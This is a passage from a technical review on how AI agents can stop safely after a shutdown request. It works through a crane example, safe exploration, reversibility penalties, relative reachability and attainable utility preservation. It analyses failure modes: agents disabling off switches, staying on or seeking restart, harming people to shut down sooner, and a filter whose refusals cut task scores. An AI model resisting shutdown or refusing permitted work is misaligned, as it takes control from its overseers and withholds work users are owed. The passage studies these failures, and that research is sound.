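*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a system in which several overseers, which may be smaller AI models, score each action that a stronger agent might take. The penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores for a baseline action, such as deferring or doing nothing. The system raises the penalty's weight, λ, after a harmful outcome and lowers it after safe ones. Above some value of λ, the agent always takes the baseline action. This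 works if the baseline action is harmless. But if the baseline is doing nothing, and doing nothing makes the agent drop a beam it is holding, every accident raises λ and makes the next accident more likely.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) treats the safe action as a term of an insurance contract. Each action with outside consequences has a fixed default that serves the same intent with less commitment. The default for "send email" is "save draft", and the default for "pay invoice" is "draft payment for approval". The agent's charge for an action is the estimated risk of carrying it out minus the estimated risk of the default. The operator can't change the default after seeing the charge, so no one can pick a default just to lower the charge. Chen states that the charge is well defined only after someone has fixed the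 default and several other elements. This seems practical for office software, where many actions have a draft version, but there is no draft version of moving a beam that is already in mid-air.

A person could also make the choice at the time. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy in which the baseline is the expected performance of an agent that hands every decision to a human. Kosoy uses this baseline to judge performance, but it could also serve as a baseline for stopping. The site-control agent would compare its plans with what would happen if it asked the operator about the beam and did as it was told. This requires an operator who answers while the crane can still hold the load.

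## Can a safe stop be defined by what can still be undone?

So far the deviation measure has been a crude count of objects out of place, which treats a scaffolding pole moved to one side the same as one that has snapped. People can put the moved pole back, so a better measure might depend on what they can still undo. This looks promising on the building site, where a crew can lift a lowered beam again but may not be able to repair the scaffolding under a fallen one.

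### Recall at any moment

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) start with a beginner flying a radio-controlled helicopter, who at first stays low enough to land safely by cutting the power. Higher up, stopping this way is no longer safe and the pilot needs a way back. Moldovan and Abbeel turn this need into a definition of safety.

An agent leaves a home state s₀ and follows some policy until a random recall time T, when somebody ends the experiment. It then switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is "δ-safe" if there is a return policy for which

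P(the agent gets back to s₀ after a recall at time T) ≥ δ

With δ at 0.98, an agent has at least a 98 per cent chance of getting home after a recall. The recall is in effect a stop request, and the return policy is a wind-down. But the condition applies before the request, while the agent is still working, so the site-control agent shouldn't pick up a beam unless it could probably put the beam down again whenever the request came.

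The agent must also know how to get back. Moldovan and Abbeel describe an agent that knows one of two routes leads back, but not which one. They count the trip as unsafe because no single return policy works in both cases. Similarly, the site-control agent doesn't have a safe wind-down if it knows that one of two patches of ground will bear the beam, but not which one.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is practical to compute. Their method first finds the best return policy, then finds the best exploration policy that keeps the chance of return high enough. They tested it on a simulated Mars rover that could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5-degree slopes. With no safety condition, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, and over 15,000 steps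 it reduced the uncertainty of its map by 3,214 on their entropy measure. With δ at 0.98 the reduction was 7,680, at 0.90 it was 12,660, and at 0.70 it was 35,975. Some caution therefore helped the rover explore, but too much removed most of the benefit. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later gave similar guarantees with less computation.

How the agent stops depends on how its home state, s₀, is defined. If s₀ is the exact state of the site at activation, the agent has to follow plan D and also remove any pipes that plumbers have laid since then. If s₀ is any state with no load in the air, the agent follows plan L, but a return that knocks down a fence also counts as a success, because the definition of s₀ doesn't include the fence.

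### A policy for going back

Robots that learn by trial and error usually need a person to put everything back after each attempt. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, had the agent learn this job as well. It has two policies with the same available actions but different rewards. The forward policy earns the task reward. The reset policy earns a reward for states that resemble the starting state, for example with the robot standing upright or a puck back where it began. The algorithm works as follows:

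1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The agent looks up the reset policy's Q-value for that action, which estimates how much reset reward it can expect afterwards. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this is the probability that a reset will succeed.
3. If the Q-value is below a threshold, Q_min, the agent drops the proposed action and hands control to the reset policy. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort.
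4. If not, the agent takes the action and carries on. The reset policy takes over at the end of the attempt.
5. If N resets in a row fail, a person puts things back by hand, which is a hard reset.

Estimates for unfamiliar states are unreliable, so the agent trains a group of networks (20 in most of the experiments) and aborts if any of them gives a value below the threshold.

All the experiments were in simulation. In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78 per cent without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. On a task of pushing a puck to a target, the agent eventually earned as much reward as one that got a hard reset after every attempt, with half as many hard resets. A two-legged running robot on a clifftop needed about a tenth as many and earned more reward, because it spent less time stuck in places it couldn't leave. With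 one reset attempt allowed, the puck pusher needed 64 per cent fewer hard resets than usual. Allowing four attempts cut the number by a further factor of 2.5 and reduced the reward by less than a quarter.

This is close to a wind-down. The two rewards correspond to U_N and U_S, and the reset policy doesn't use the task reward, so it could still be sound when the operators no longer trust U_N. A stop request could replace the low Q-value as the signal to switch. N would then limit how long the agent may keep trying before people step in.

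One important difference is that a reset goes all the way back to the starting state, as plan D does, unless the designer describes that state loosely. The method also assumes that the agent can return from at least one of the states that earn the most task reward. In a grid world with two equally good goals, one of them a dead end, the reset policy kept the agent out of the dead end. But if the only goal is a finished building that nobody can take down, the same rule would stop the agent from finishing it. Eysenbach and colleagues list two more limits. The agent has to get into dangerous states, or similar ones, before it learns to avoid them. It also treats all hard resets as equally bad, so a broken wine glass counts the same as a block pushed out of reach.

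### When the reset comes too late

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tested Leave No Trace and several other methods in simulated worlds where the degree of irreversibility could be varied. In one world, the agent has to get past a sink that pulls too strongly for it to escape. With the largest sink, Leave No Trace agents almost always became permanently trapped. None did in a world with the same layout but a weaker pull, so the failures came from irreversibility and not from the difficulty of the route.

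The researchers also built a shield that monitors the agent's chance of recovery and takes over when that chance gets low. At a moderate sink size, the shield cut the share of trapped runs from 63 per cent to zero. A shield given perfect information about which states were recoverable avoided the trap at every sink size, but with the two largest sinks the agent never reached its goal.

A robot arm pushing a cube near the edge of a table did much worse. The shield predicted falls very well once the hazard was more than minimal, scoring between 0.976 and 0.996 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but it hardly ever prevented them. In the hardest setting shown, the arm lost the cube in 95 per cent of runs whether it had no shield, the learned shield or perfect knowledge, because it couldn't reach round in front of a cube that was already sliding. Similarly, a good estimate of what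 is recoverable won't give an agent a way to wind down after a stop request if none exists. The agent has to keep one available beforehand, as Moldovan and Abbeel's condition requires.

Estimating reversibility from experience has its own problems. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, keep a running estimate Φ of how often the agent gets back to its previous state within K steps of an action, and subtract λ(1 − Φ) from the reward. Because Φ measures how often the agent did go back rather than whether it could have, an agent that always leaves lowered beams on the ground would learn that lowering a beam is irreversible. Their method also has a rollback, which returns the agent to its previous state when an action turns out badly. The method reduced falls in a simple cliff-walking task by over 99.8 per cent, but when they removed parts of it one at a time, they found that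 the critical part was rollback, and a building site has no command that restores its previous state.

In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues introduced another approach, which learns reversibility from the order in which states usually occur. If one state nearly always comes after another, the change is probably irreversible. Shaik and Venkataraman object that this method can't distinguish a lost object from a safe one when both lie still, since nothing changes in either case. That matters for shutdown because the lowered beam and the fallen beam both lie still after the agent stops.

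Some recent designs use a fixed reset policy instead of learning one. The driving system in *ReBound* (2026) uses a model-based controller to recover the car after a collision, and returns control to the learned driver only after the car has gone a set number of steps without another collision. Engineers can examine this controller in advance, but it acts only after a collision has happened.

### Counting lost options

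The plain reversibility penalty is 1 − R(s_t; s′_t), where R is the reachability of the baseline state s′_t from the actual state s_t. The penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent takes one irreversible action, so any further damage adds nothing to it. For example, an agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and after it breaks the first one, setting fire to the kitchen would not increase its penalty.

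Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks at every state and not only the baseline. It first defines the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ_r^N]

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor. If y is three steps away and γ_r is 0.99, reachability is 0.99³, or 0.970. If y is out of reach forever, it is 0. With γ_r at 1, only the probability of ever getting there matters. The deviation is then the average loss of reachability over all the states in the set S:

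d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ over s of max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

The penalty counts only states that have become harder to reach, so states that have become easier to reach don't offset them. Breaking an egg puts every state with that egg intact out of reach, but the penalty for this is limited, and a large enough task reward can outweigh it. Burning the kitchen puts many more states out of reach, so its penalty is larger. The agent can therefore make the irreversible change its task requires and still have a reason to avoid others.

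This sensitivity to size is weaker than it sounds. In their worked example with two vases, the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one, because half of the four states are now out of reach, and 0.75 for breaking both. With a hundred vases and no discounting, the penalty for the first is still 0.5 and the tenth adds less than 0.001, so an agent that has already broken several has little reason to spare the others. The penalty is also the same for any fragile object that is either intact or broken, whether it is a mug or a dam, because breaking it puts half the states out of reach. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback, but then the penalty depends on human preferences after all.

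No real site returns to exactly the same state. The paper's appendix handles this by giving partial credit for reaching states that are similar to the target, as measured by some distance. Someone then has to decide what counts as similar enough, such as whether a beam can lie a metre to the left.

### The three plans on a small graph

Four states of the building site are enough to calculate the measure for plans H, L and D:

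- A: the beam is in the air, the scaffolding is sound and the building is up.
- G: the beam is on the ground, the scaffolding is sound and the building is up.
- E: the beam is on the ground, the scaffolding is sound and the building is gone.
- F: the beam has fallen and the scaffolding is wrecked.

The stop request comes in state A. Plan H ends in F, plan L in G and plan D in E. It takes 3 steps to move between A and G in either direction, 197 to move between G and E, and 1 to move from A to F. No route leads out of F, because nobody can reach the building to work on it without scaffolding. Assuming a crew can work the crane, the routes stay open after the agent has switched off.

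All four states are reachable from A, G and E, but only F is reachable from F. If γ_r is 1 and the baseline is the state at the time of the request, plan H makes three of the four states unreachable, so its deviation is 0.75. Plans L and D keep all four reachable, so their deviation is 0.

| Baseline | γ_r | H, halt | L, lower the beam | D, dismantle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State at the request (A) | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
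| State at the request (A) | 0.99 | 0.526 | 0.015 | 0.639 |
| State before activation (E) | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| State before activation (E) | 0.99 | 0.318 | 0.215 | 0 |
| Inaction from the request (F) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction from the request (F) | 0.99 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.217 |

The undiscounted version works well with either of the first two baselines. If the agent is penalized once, for the site's final state, the scores are 1 − 0.75λ for H, 0.970 for L and 0.134 for D. L scores highest whenever λ is above 0.04, with no upper limit. Holding the beam in the air forever scores 0, because it loses no options but earns nothing for switching off. The agent now chooses L even when the baseline is the state before activation, which made it demolish the building when the measure counted objects, because the building doesn't count as a loss as long as somebody could still take it down.

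With inaction as the baseline, the agent drops the beam, as it must under any measure that is zero for identical outcomes.

Discounting makes the results odder. Measured from the state at the time of the request, dismantling the building counts as a larger deviation (0.639) than permanently wrecking the scaffolding (0.526), because rebuilding would take so long. About half of plan L's small deviation comes from state F. Once the beam is on the ground, wrecking the scaffolding takes 4 steps instead of 1, which the measure counts as a lost option.

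As with the count of objects, the good result depends on nobody else changing the site. If the plumbers cut a channel in the floor that nobody can fill in again, half of the states become unreachable. With γ_r at 1, the agent locks the gate to prevent this whenever λ is above 0.02. It needs a λ above 0.04 to save the scaffolding, so any λ high enough to do that also makes it lock the gate.

### Results in grid worlds

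Krakovna and colleagues compared plain unreachability with relative reachability in four small environments. The sushi and vase environments test for interference and offsetting. In the box environment, the agent has to move a box that blocks its way. It can take the short route and push the box into a corner, where it is stuck forever, or take a slightly longer route and push it to one side. In the last environment, the agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise end the run before it reaches its goal.

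| Environment | Measure | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Unreachability | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the sushi |
| Sushi | Relative reachability | Takes the sushi | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the sushi |
| Vase | Unreachability | Keeps the vase safe | Puts it back to break if discounted | Keeps the vase safe |
| Vase | Relative reachability | Keeps the vase safe | Puts it back to break in 3 of 4 versions | Keeps the vase safe |
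| Box | Unreachability | Box in the corner | Box in the corner | Box in the corner |
| Box | Relative reachability | Box to the side | Box to the side | Box to the side |
| Off switch | Unreachability | Leaves the switch | Leaves the switch | Not tested |
| Off switch | Relative reachability | Leaves the switch | Disables it if only losses count | Not tested |

The box results support relative reachability most clearly. Both ways of moving the box make the starting state unreachable, so plain unreachability gives both the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter route, which pushes the box into a corner. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for pushing the box into the corner than for moving it the other way.

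These results show how the penalties perform with a well-chosen λ. For every penalty in every environment, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of λ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designer really wanted. Nobody has such a score for a building site, so λ can't be chosen this way there.

The off switch matters most for shutdown. With inaction as the baseline, the versions of relative reachability that count only losses made the agent disable the switch. This is probably because the switch ends the run in the baseline, after which little or nothing is reachable. An agent that keeps itself running can reach more, and a measure that ignores gains does not penalize this. With versions that also counted gains, the agent left the switch alone. On the four-state graph with γ_r at 1, counting gains changes nothing for the first two baselines,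 so it looks like the better choice for a wind-down. But Krakovna and colleagues warn that it can also discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

The future-task method from 2020 gives a reason to care about reachability. Side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. Krakovna and colleagues pick the future task at random from all the states the agent might have to bring about. Plain reversibility is the special case where the only possible future task is to restore the starting state. In a deterministic environment, if the future tasks are filtered through a baseline policy, the reward gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

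The tests used five grid worlds. Two were box-pushing puzzles with coins that disappear when the agent collects them, so the task makes the starting state unreachable. In those puzzles, and in the box environment, an agent with a reward for reversibility caused as many side effects as one without it: 1 per run with the single box, 2 in the smaller puzzle and 3 in the larger. The exact future-task method with a baseline policy caused no side effects and no interference in four of the environments, but ran out of memory in the larger puzzle. A neural network that approximated it caused 0.53 side effects per run in the smaller puzzle and 1.04 in the larger. Those figures are much lower than the reversibility agent's 2 and 3, but the puzzles have only two or three boxes. The exact form of relative reachability has the same scaling problem, because it needs the reachability between every pair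 of states.

More recent work has often used other forms of the idea. For instance, Overman and Bayati discuss relative reachability but base their system of overseers on attainable utility preservation, which measures how well the agent could pursue many different goals.

### Harmless losses and harm that can be undone

The measure can fail to distinguish a safe stop from an unsafe one when every way of stopping is irreversible. Suppose the stop request comes while the agent is pouring a concrete column. It can finish the pour, which leaves a sound column, or halt, which leaves half a column that will set and may later collapse. The possible states are wet concrete, a sound column and a weak one. The wet concrete can become either column, but neither column can become anything else. With γ_r at 1 and the wet concrete as the baseline, each column makes two of the three states unreachable,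 so both have a deviation of 2/3. The agent then chooses the option that lets it switch off sooner, so it halts and leaves the weak column.

Blocking every irreversible action avoids this choice only by giving up useful work. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a filter for AI agents that handle simulated customer-service requests. Before each action that changes something, the filter looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it. It scores the sequence by its weakest step and refuses the action if the score is below 0.80. Across six models and three kinds of business, the filter raised average task scores in only 8 of the 18 combinations. It helped four of the weaker models with airline bookings. But in the retail tasks, which depend most on what the customer wants, the scores of the two strongest models fell by more than half, from 0.455 to 0.213 and from 0.383 to 0.173.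 Kang and colleagues note that these scores don't measure how much harm the filter prevented, so some of the refusals may have been justified, even though customers often want things that can't be undone.

Reversible changes can also do harm. If the crane switches off with its arm across a hospital entrance, ambulances can't get in all night, but a crew can swing the arm away the next morning. With γ_r at 1, this counts as no deviation. Now suppose a crew can also rebuild the scaffolding, and getting from F back to G takes 50 steps. With γ_r at 1, plan H no longer loses any options, and the agent drops the beam. With γ_r at 0.99 and the state at the request as the baseline, H's deviation is 0.207, so the agent chooses L if λ is above about 0.15. Discounting helps, but it measures harm by how long the repair takes, so a blocked hospital entrance would count as trivial because moving the arm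 is quick.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort the actions of AI agents by how reversible they are, but they decline to use reversibility as a substitute for severity, because an action that somebody can later make up for may still do serious harm first. They also found that undoing an action can cause harm. In tests on text files, an agent edited a file, another writer changed a different paragraph, and restoring a copy of the original then erased the second writer's work every time. A method that merged the changes kept that work every time. Disclosure can't be undone, because people who have read a message still know what it said after it is deleted.

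Defenders of reversibility can reply that its purpose is to protect people's chance to correct mistakes, not to measure harm. When operators ask an agent to stop, they have often just found out that they specified something badly, and they may not yet know what they want instead. If the agent leaves as many options open as possible, they can decide later without having to tell it in advance what matters. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which states that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility", develops a version of this idea for AI agents whose instructions change halfway through a task. If a later instruction conflicts with something the agent has already done, the agent can reverse any action that has an exact inverse. Some other actions can only be compensated for, which takes extra work, and the effects of the rest are permanent.

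This reply is convincing when one way of stopping keeps more options open than the others, as plan L does when the scaffolding can't be rebuilt. It helps much less with the concrete column, where the agent has to decide which option to give up, or with the hospital entrance, where the harm is over before anyone can correct it. It also depends on who can make the correction. Waghmare and Sufi count a state as restorable only if it is fully recorded, the party responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. But as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, the future-task method protects the agent's own options. If the crane works only under the agent's control, the agent can raise the lowered beam again but the crew can't.

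## Would attainable utility preservation produce a safe stop?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures an agent's impact by how much its actions change what the agent itself could achieve. Turner and colleagues start from everyday examples of unrelated abilities affecting each other. Someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, and someone who spends an hour reading has less time for woodworking. If an agent's abilities are linked in the same way, penalizing changes in its ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals may also protect its ability to pursue the right goal, which the designers haven't managed to write down.

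"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" presents the method as a way to keep correction possible. In the paper, designers give the agent a reward, watch what goes wrong, correct the reward and let the agent try again. The correction comes too late if the agent has already broken equipment that the next attempt needs.

### The penalty step by step

Besides the ordinary reward R, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, R₁ to R_N. These are stand-in goals, used only to measure what the agent could do. For each one the agent learns a Q-value, Q_i(s, a). This is the total discounted reward it could collect under R_i if it took action a in state s and from then on did its best to earn R_i. The penalty compares each action with the no-op, ∅:

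Penalty(s, a) = Σ over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Because the differences are absolute, a gain in ability counts as much as a loss. The units of the auxiliary rewards are arbitrary, so Turner and colleagues divide by the total that the agent could achieve after doing nothing, which has to be above zero:

Scale(s) = Σ over i of Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

They suggest reading λ, loosely, as how badly the designer suspects R of being wrong.

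Suppose the crane's empty hook hangs over the north corner of the building site, ten steps from the south corner. There are three auxiliary rewards. The first gives 1 per step when the hook is over the north corner, the second gives 1 when it is over the south corner, and the third gives 1 when the scaffolding is sound. With γ at 0.99, a reward that the agent can collect at every step from now on has a value of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100.

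| | Do nothing | Swing one step south | Same swing, wrecking the scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook over the north corner | 100 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Hook over the south corner | 90.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Scaffolding sound | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1.9 | 101.9 |
| Penalty divided by scale | 0 | 0.007 | 0.351 |

With λ at 0.67, the usual setting in the experiments below, the penalty is 0.004 for the harmless swing and 0.235 for the destructive one. The harmless swing barely changes what the agent can achieve, because it can always swing back. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing the job, it will make a detour of a dozen steps to spare the scaffolding.

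### Five grid worlds

Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in five grid worlds, each with one side effect that wasn't part of the agent's reward. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square in four of the worlds and for rescuing a vase in the fifth. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps. The side effect, if it occurred, took 2 points off a hidden score. Each of the 30 auxiliary rewards gave every state a random number between 0 and 1, so they contained no information about what the designers wanted.

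The agent should not push a crate into a corner, bump into a pacing person, disable its off switch, put the rescued vase back on the belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. In the off-switch world, the episode ends before the agent can reach the goal unless it disables the switch within two steps. The best outcome there is for the agent to leave the switch alone and fail the task.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
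|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Looks only one step ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Counts only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Compares with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Compares with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
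| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Relative reachability did badly here partly because Turner and colleagues tested it with a never-acted baseline and a measure that counted only losses. They expect it would pass all five tests with their own baseline and absolute differences, which count gains as well. If so, those two choices explain more of attainable utility preservation's success than the move from reachable states to attainable goals. More surprisingly, the penalty needed little information, and five random auxiliary rewards were enough in the crate world.

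### Why the agent leaves the switch alone

An agent that is off can't pursue any goal, so its attainable utility is zero for every auxiliary reward. In the off-switch world, an agent that does nothing gets shut off. If it disables the switch, it can do much better at nearly all of its auxiliary goals than it would by default, and the penalty counts that gain as a large impact. An agent whose penalty counts only losses disables the switch, as the relative reachability agent did in the earlier tests.

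The comparison also has to cover enough future steps. Turner and colleagues give the example of a single auxiliary reward that gives 1 for every step the agent is on. With γ at 0.996, disabling the switch now has a value of 250, and waiting one step before disabling it has a value of 249. A one-step comparison therefore gives a penalty of only 1, even though the agent would be shut off permanently if it didn't disable the switch. Agents that used this comparison left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. Full AUP uses the inaction rollouts described earlier, over a nine-step window. By the end of the rollouts, the agent is still on if it started by disabling the switch and off if it started with the no-op.

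Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) presents an earlier version of the penalty and works through some variations. In one, the agent first believes that shutdown is unlikely and then sees a person getting the switch ready. From that moment, doing nothing leads to shutdown, so any resistance counts as a change. But when the agent expects to stay on, switching itself off counts as a change. Turner presents this as an advantage, since the agent respects whatever people were going to do anyway. The 2019 paper likewise states that the agent should accept shutdown without having any reason to shut itself down.

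Preserving attainable utility is a sensible aim for an agent doing a task, but an awkward starting point for a shutdown utility, which has to give the agent a reason to switch off.

### A larger test

The grid worlds had a few dozen states each. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have, so one disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones, and green patterns don't affect its reward. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end of an episode differ from how they would have developed without the agent.

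Learning Q-values for dozens of random rewards would have taken far too long in a game of this size, so the researchers used one auxiliary reward. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent another million steps learning Q-values for this reward and 3.9 million learning the task, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The formula had no scale term. The comparison below is with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without a penalty.

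| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder method, which penalized every cell that differed from the start, caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the tasks where little moves by itself. But the agent earned less reward under it, and usually earned nothing and wandered about when new cells appeared at random. So AUP did best where the world changes on its own, as a building site does.

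Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than using one, which surprised Turner and colleagues because more had been better in the grid worlds. They also warn that effects far away from the agent may not show up in its own attainable utility. When λ went well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving altogether, but it was still on, and none of the four tasks required it to switch off.

### When the agent must switch itself off

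Suppose now that the operators send a stop request, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for switching itself off. Nobody will cut the power if it does nothing. Once it is off, all its Q-values are zero, so

Penalty(s, off) = Σ over i of |0 − Q_i(s, ∅)| = Scale(s)

For switching off, the penalty divided by the scale is 1 whatever the auxiliary rewards are, so the agent's net reward is 1 − λ. Turner and colleagues report the same figure for reaching the goal square, which ends the episode and prevents the agent from doing anything else. Their agents never finished the task when λ was above 1. By the same arithmetic, an agent told to switch off stays on when λ is above 1.

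The designer can easily solve this part of the problem by making the reward for switching off larger than λ. A more serious difficulty is that the agent's attainable utility is zero after any shutdown, so the penalty for switching off is the same whether the beam is on the ground or on top of the scaffolding.

We can use the four states from the reachability calculation to see how attainable utility preservation affects the three plans. The agent has one auxiliary reward for each state, worth 1 for every step the site is in that state. If the agent is on and the beam is safely on the ground (state G), its attainable utilities are 97.0 for the beam in the air, 100 for the beam on the ground, 13.8 for the building gone and 96.1 for the scaffolding wrecked, which add up to 306.9. After the beam has fallen (state F), the agent can attain 100 for the scaffolding wrecked and 0 for the other three.

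Under plan H, the agent switches off with the beam in the air. The no-op would also have let the beam fall, so the penalty is the difference between 0 and 100, which is 1 after scaling. Under plan L, the first two lowering steps add no penalty, because the beam would still fall if the agent stopped halfway. The last step leads to G instead of F, and the changes add up to 214.8, or 2.15 after division by the scale of 100. Switching off then adds another 1. With undiscounted penalties, H scores 1 − λ and L scores 0.970 − 3.15λ.

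H scores higher for every λ. By this measure, saving the scaffolding has more than twice the impact of the agent permanently switching itself off. If λ is above 1, the agent does neither and stays on. It can let the beam fall or keep holding it up, and it scores 0 either way.

In the SafeLife paper's version, which has no scale, the penalty for switching off is λ times the agent's average attainable utility. This is 76.7λ with the scaffolding sound and 25λ with it wrecked, so this version also has the odd result that the agent incurs a smaller penalty for switching off after an accident.

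### Changing what the penalty counts

The next table gives the scores for H and L under several modified versions of the penalty. The scores are this reference's own calculations and use the same four states.

| Version | H, halt | L, lower the beam | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 − λ | 0.970 − 3.15λ | H if λ is below 1, otherwise stays on |
| Only losses count | 1 − λ | 0.970 − 1.04λ | H if λ is below 1, otherwise stays on |
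| Only gains count | 1 | 0.970 − 2.11λ | H |
| No-op means off for good | 1 | 0.970 | H |
| Crew's losses, compared with inaction | 1 | 0.970 − 0.04λ | H |
| Crew's losses, compared with the state at the request | 1 − 0.68λ | 0.970 − 0.02λ | L if λ is above about 0.045 |

Turner later published a version of the penalty that counts only gains in ability. He had come to see the pursuit of power as the main danger from goal-directed agents, and an agent that loses abilities isn't gaining power. This change removes the penalty on switching off, but also the penalty on breaking things, since breakages mostly reduce what the agent can do. One reader objected that some catastrophes, such as killing someone, needn't raise an agent's power at all. Turner replied by asking why the agent would be motivated to do that, since agents mostly have reason to harm people in order to gain power. His reply is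 less convincing after a stop request, because an agent that gets more reward for switching off sooner has a motive to let the beam fall on whoever is underneath, even though it gains no power by doing so.

Another repair is to make the no-op the same as being off. The paper on relative reachability did this for one step at a time, but an agent that is off for only one step regains its abilities at the next, so switching off permanently is still penalized. This reference's own variant makes the no-op mean staying off permanently. Every rollout then ends with the agent off and its attainable utility at zero, so every action has a penalty of zero. The scale is also zero, so the designer has to divide by something else. The agent halts only because halting is quickest, and it could wreck the site first without penalty. With a one-step comparison instead, the agent halts because each step it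 stays on to lower the beam incurs almost the maximum penalty.

Operators might achieve much the same by announcing that they will cut the power in ten steps. The agent then no longer has to switch itself off, only to leave the power supply alone, which AUP is good at. But the agent will soon be off whatever it does, so its long-term abilities are again zero in every case. In the discussion of the 2018 post, a reader described a similar scheme, in which an agent arranges its own shutdown a hundred steps ahead so that it can do as it likes until then. *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes two safeguards that would apply. The method can also measure the agent's abilities immediately after each action, and it forbids everything except the no-op when its unit of impact falls to zero. The second safeguard stops the agent from doing as it likes before the shutdown, but on the building site it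 also stops the agent from lowering the beam during the ten steps.

Another idea original to this reference is to let the agent expect a restart. If the agent is certain to be running again ten steps after it switches off, and nothing else changes, it keeps 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, of its attainable utility, so the penalty for switching off is only 0.096λ. If the chance of a restart is one half, the penalty is 0.548λ, so the agent has a reason to make sure that somebody turns it back on. Turner's post lists how an agent would reason about being shut off and then reactivated as an unsolved problem.

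### Whose abilities?

None of these changes produces plan L, because each still measures what the agent can do. Turner considered measuring what people can do instead. In the 2018 post he calls this "pretty complicated" and uses the agent's attainable utility as a proxy, which he says also gives more desirable behaviour. The proxy is often reasonable while the agent is working, since wrecked scaffolding hinders both the agent and the crew. At shutdown it no longer tracks what the crew can do, because the agent's abilities fall to zero while the crew's hardly change.

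A reader of the post objected that an AI penalised for changing what people could attain would never help anyone. Counting only people's losses avoids this problem, and after a stop request nobody expects much more help. There is some precedent for measuring another party's prospects. The SafeLife paper mentions empathic deep Q-learning, which preserves the value that another agent in the same environment can obtain.

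Suppose the crew on the site can take over the crane, so that the four attainable utilities are theirs. If the baseline is the state at the time of the request, plan H reduces what they could have attained by 68 per cent and plan L reduces it by about 2 per cent. The agent then lowers the beam for any λ above about 0.045. If the baseline is inaction, the agent still drops the beam, because the crew would have lost the scaffolding anyway if it had done nothing. So both the measure and the baseline have to change, but the new baseline restores the agent's reason to lock out the plumbers.

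The same question applies to relative reachability. The earlier calculation gave plan L a deviation of zero by assuming that a crew could work the crane after the agent had switched off. If only the agent's own routes count and reachability isn't discounted, all four states are out of reach after any of the three plans. H, L and D then each have a deviation of 1 and score 1 − λ, 0.970 − λ and 0.134 − λ, so the agent drops the beam. Turner's post raises the related worry that this penalty might give agents a stronger incentive to survive, since an agent that has been shut off can't reach any of the states it could reach before.

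Measuring people's abilities requires a model of those people. If the agent assumes that the crew can do everything the agent can, it may leave the site in a condition that only a machine could fix. The designer also has to decide whose abilities to measure, because the crew, the contractor and the tenants may need different things from the same crane.

### Is an interrupted plan safe?

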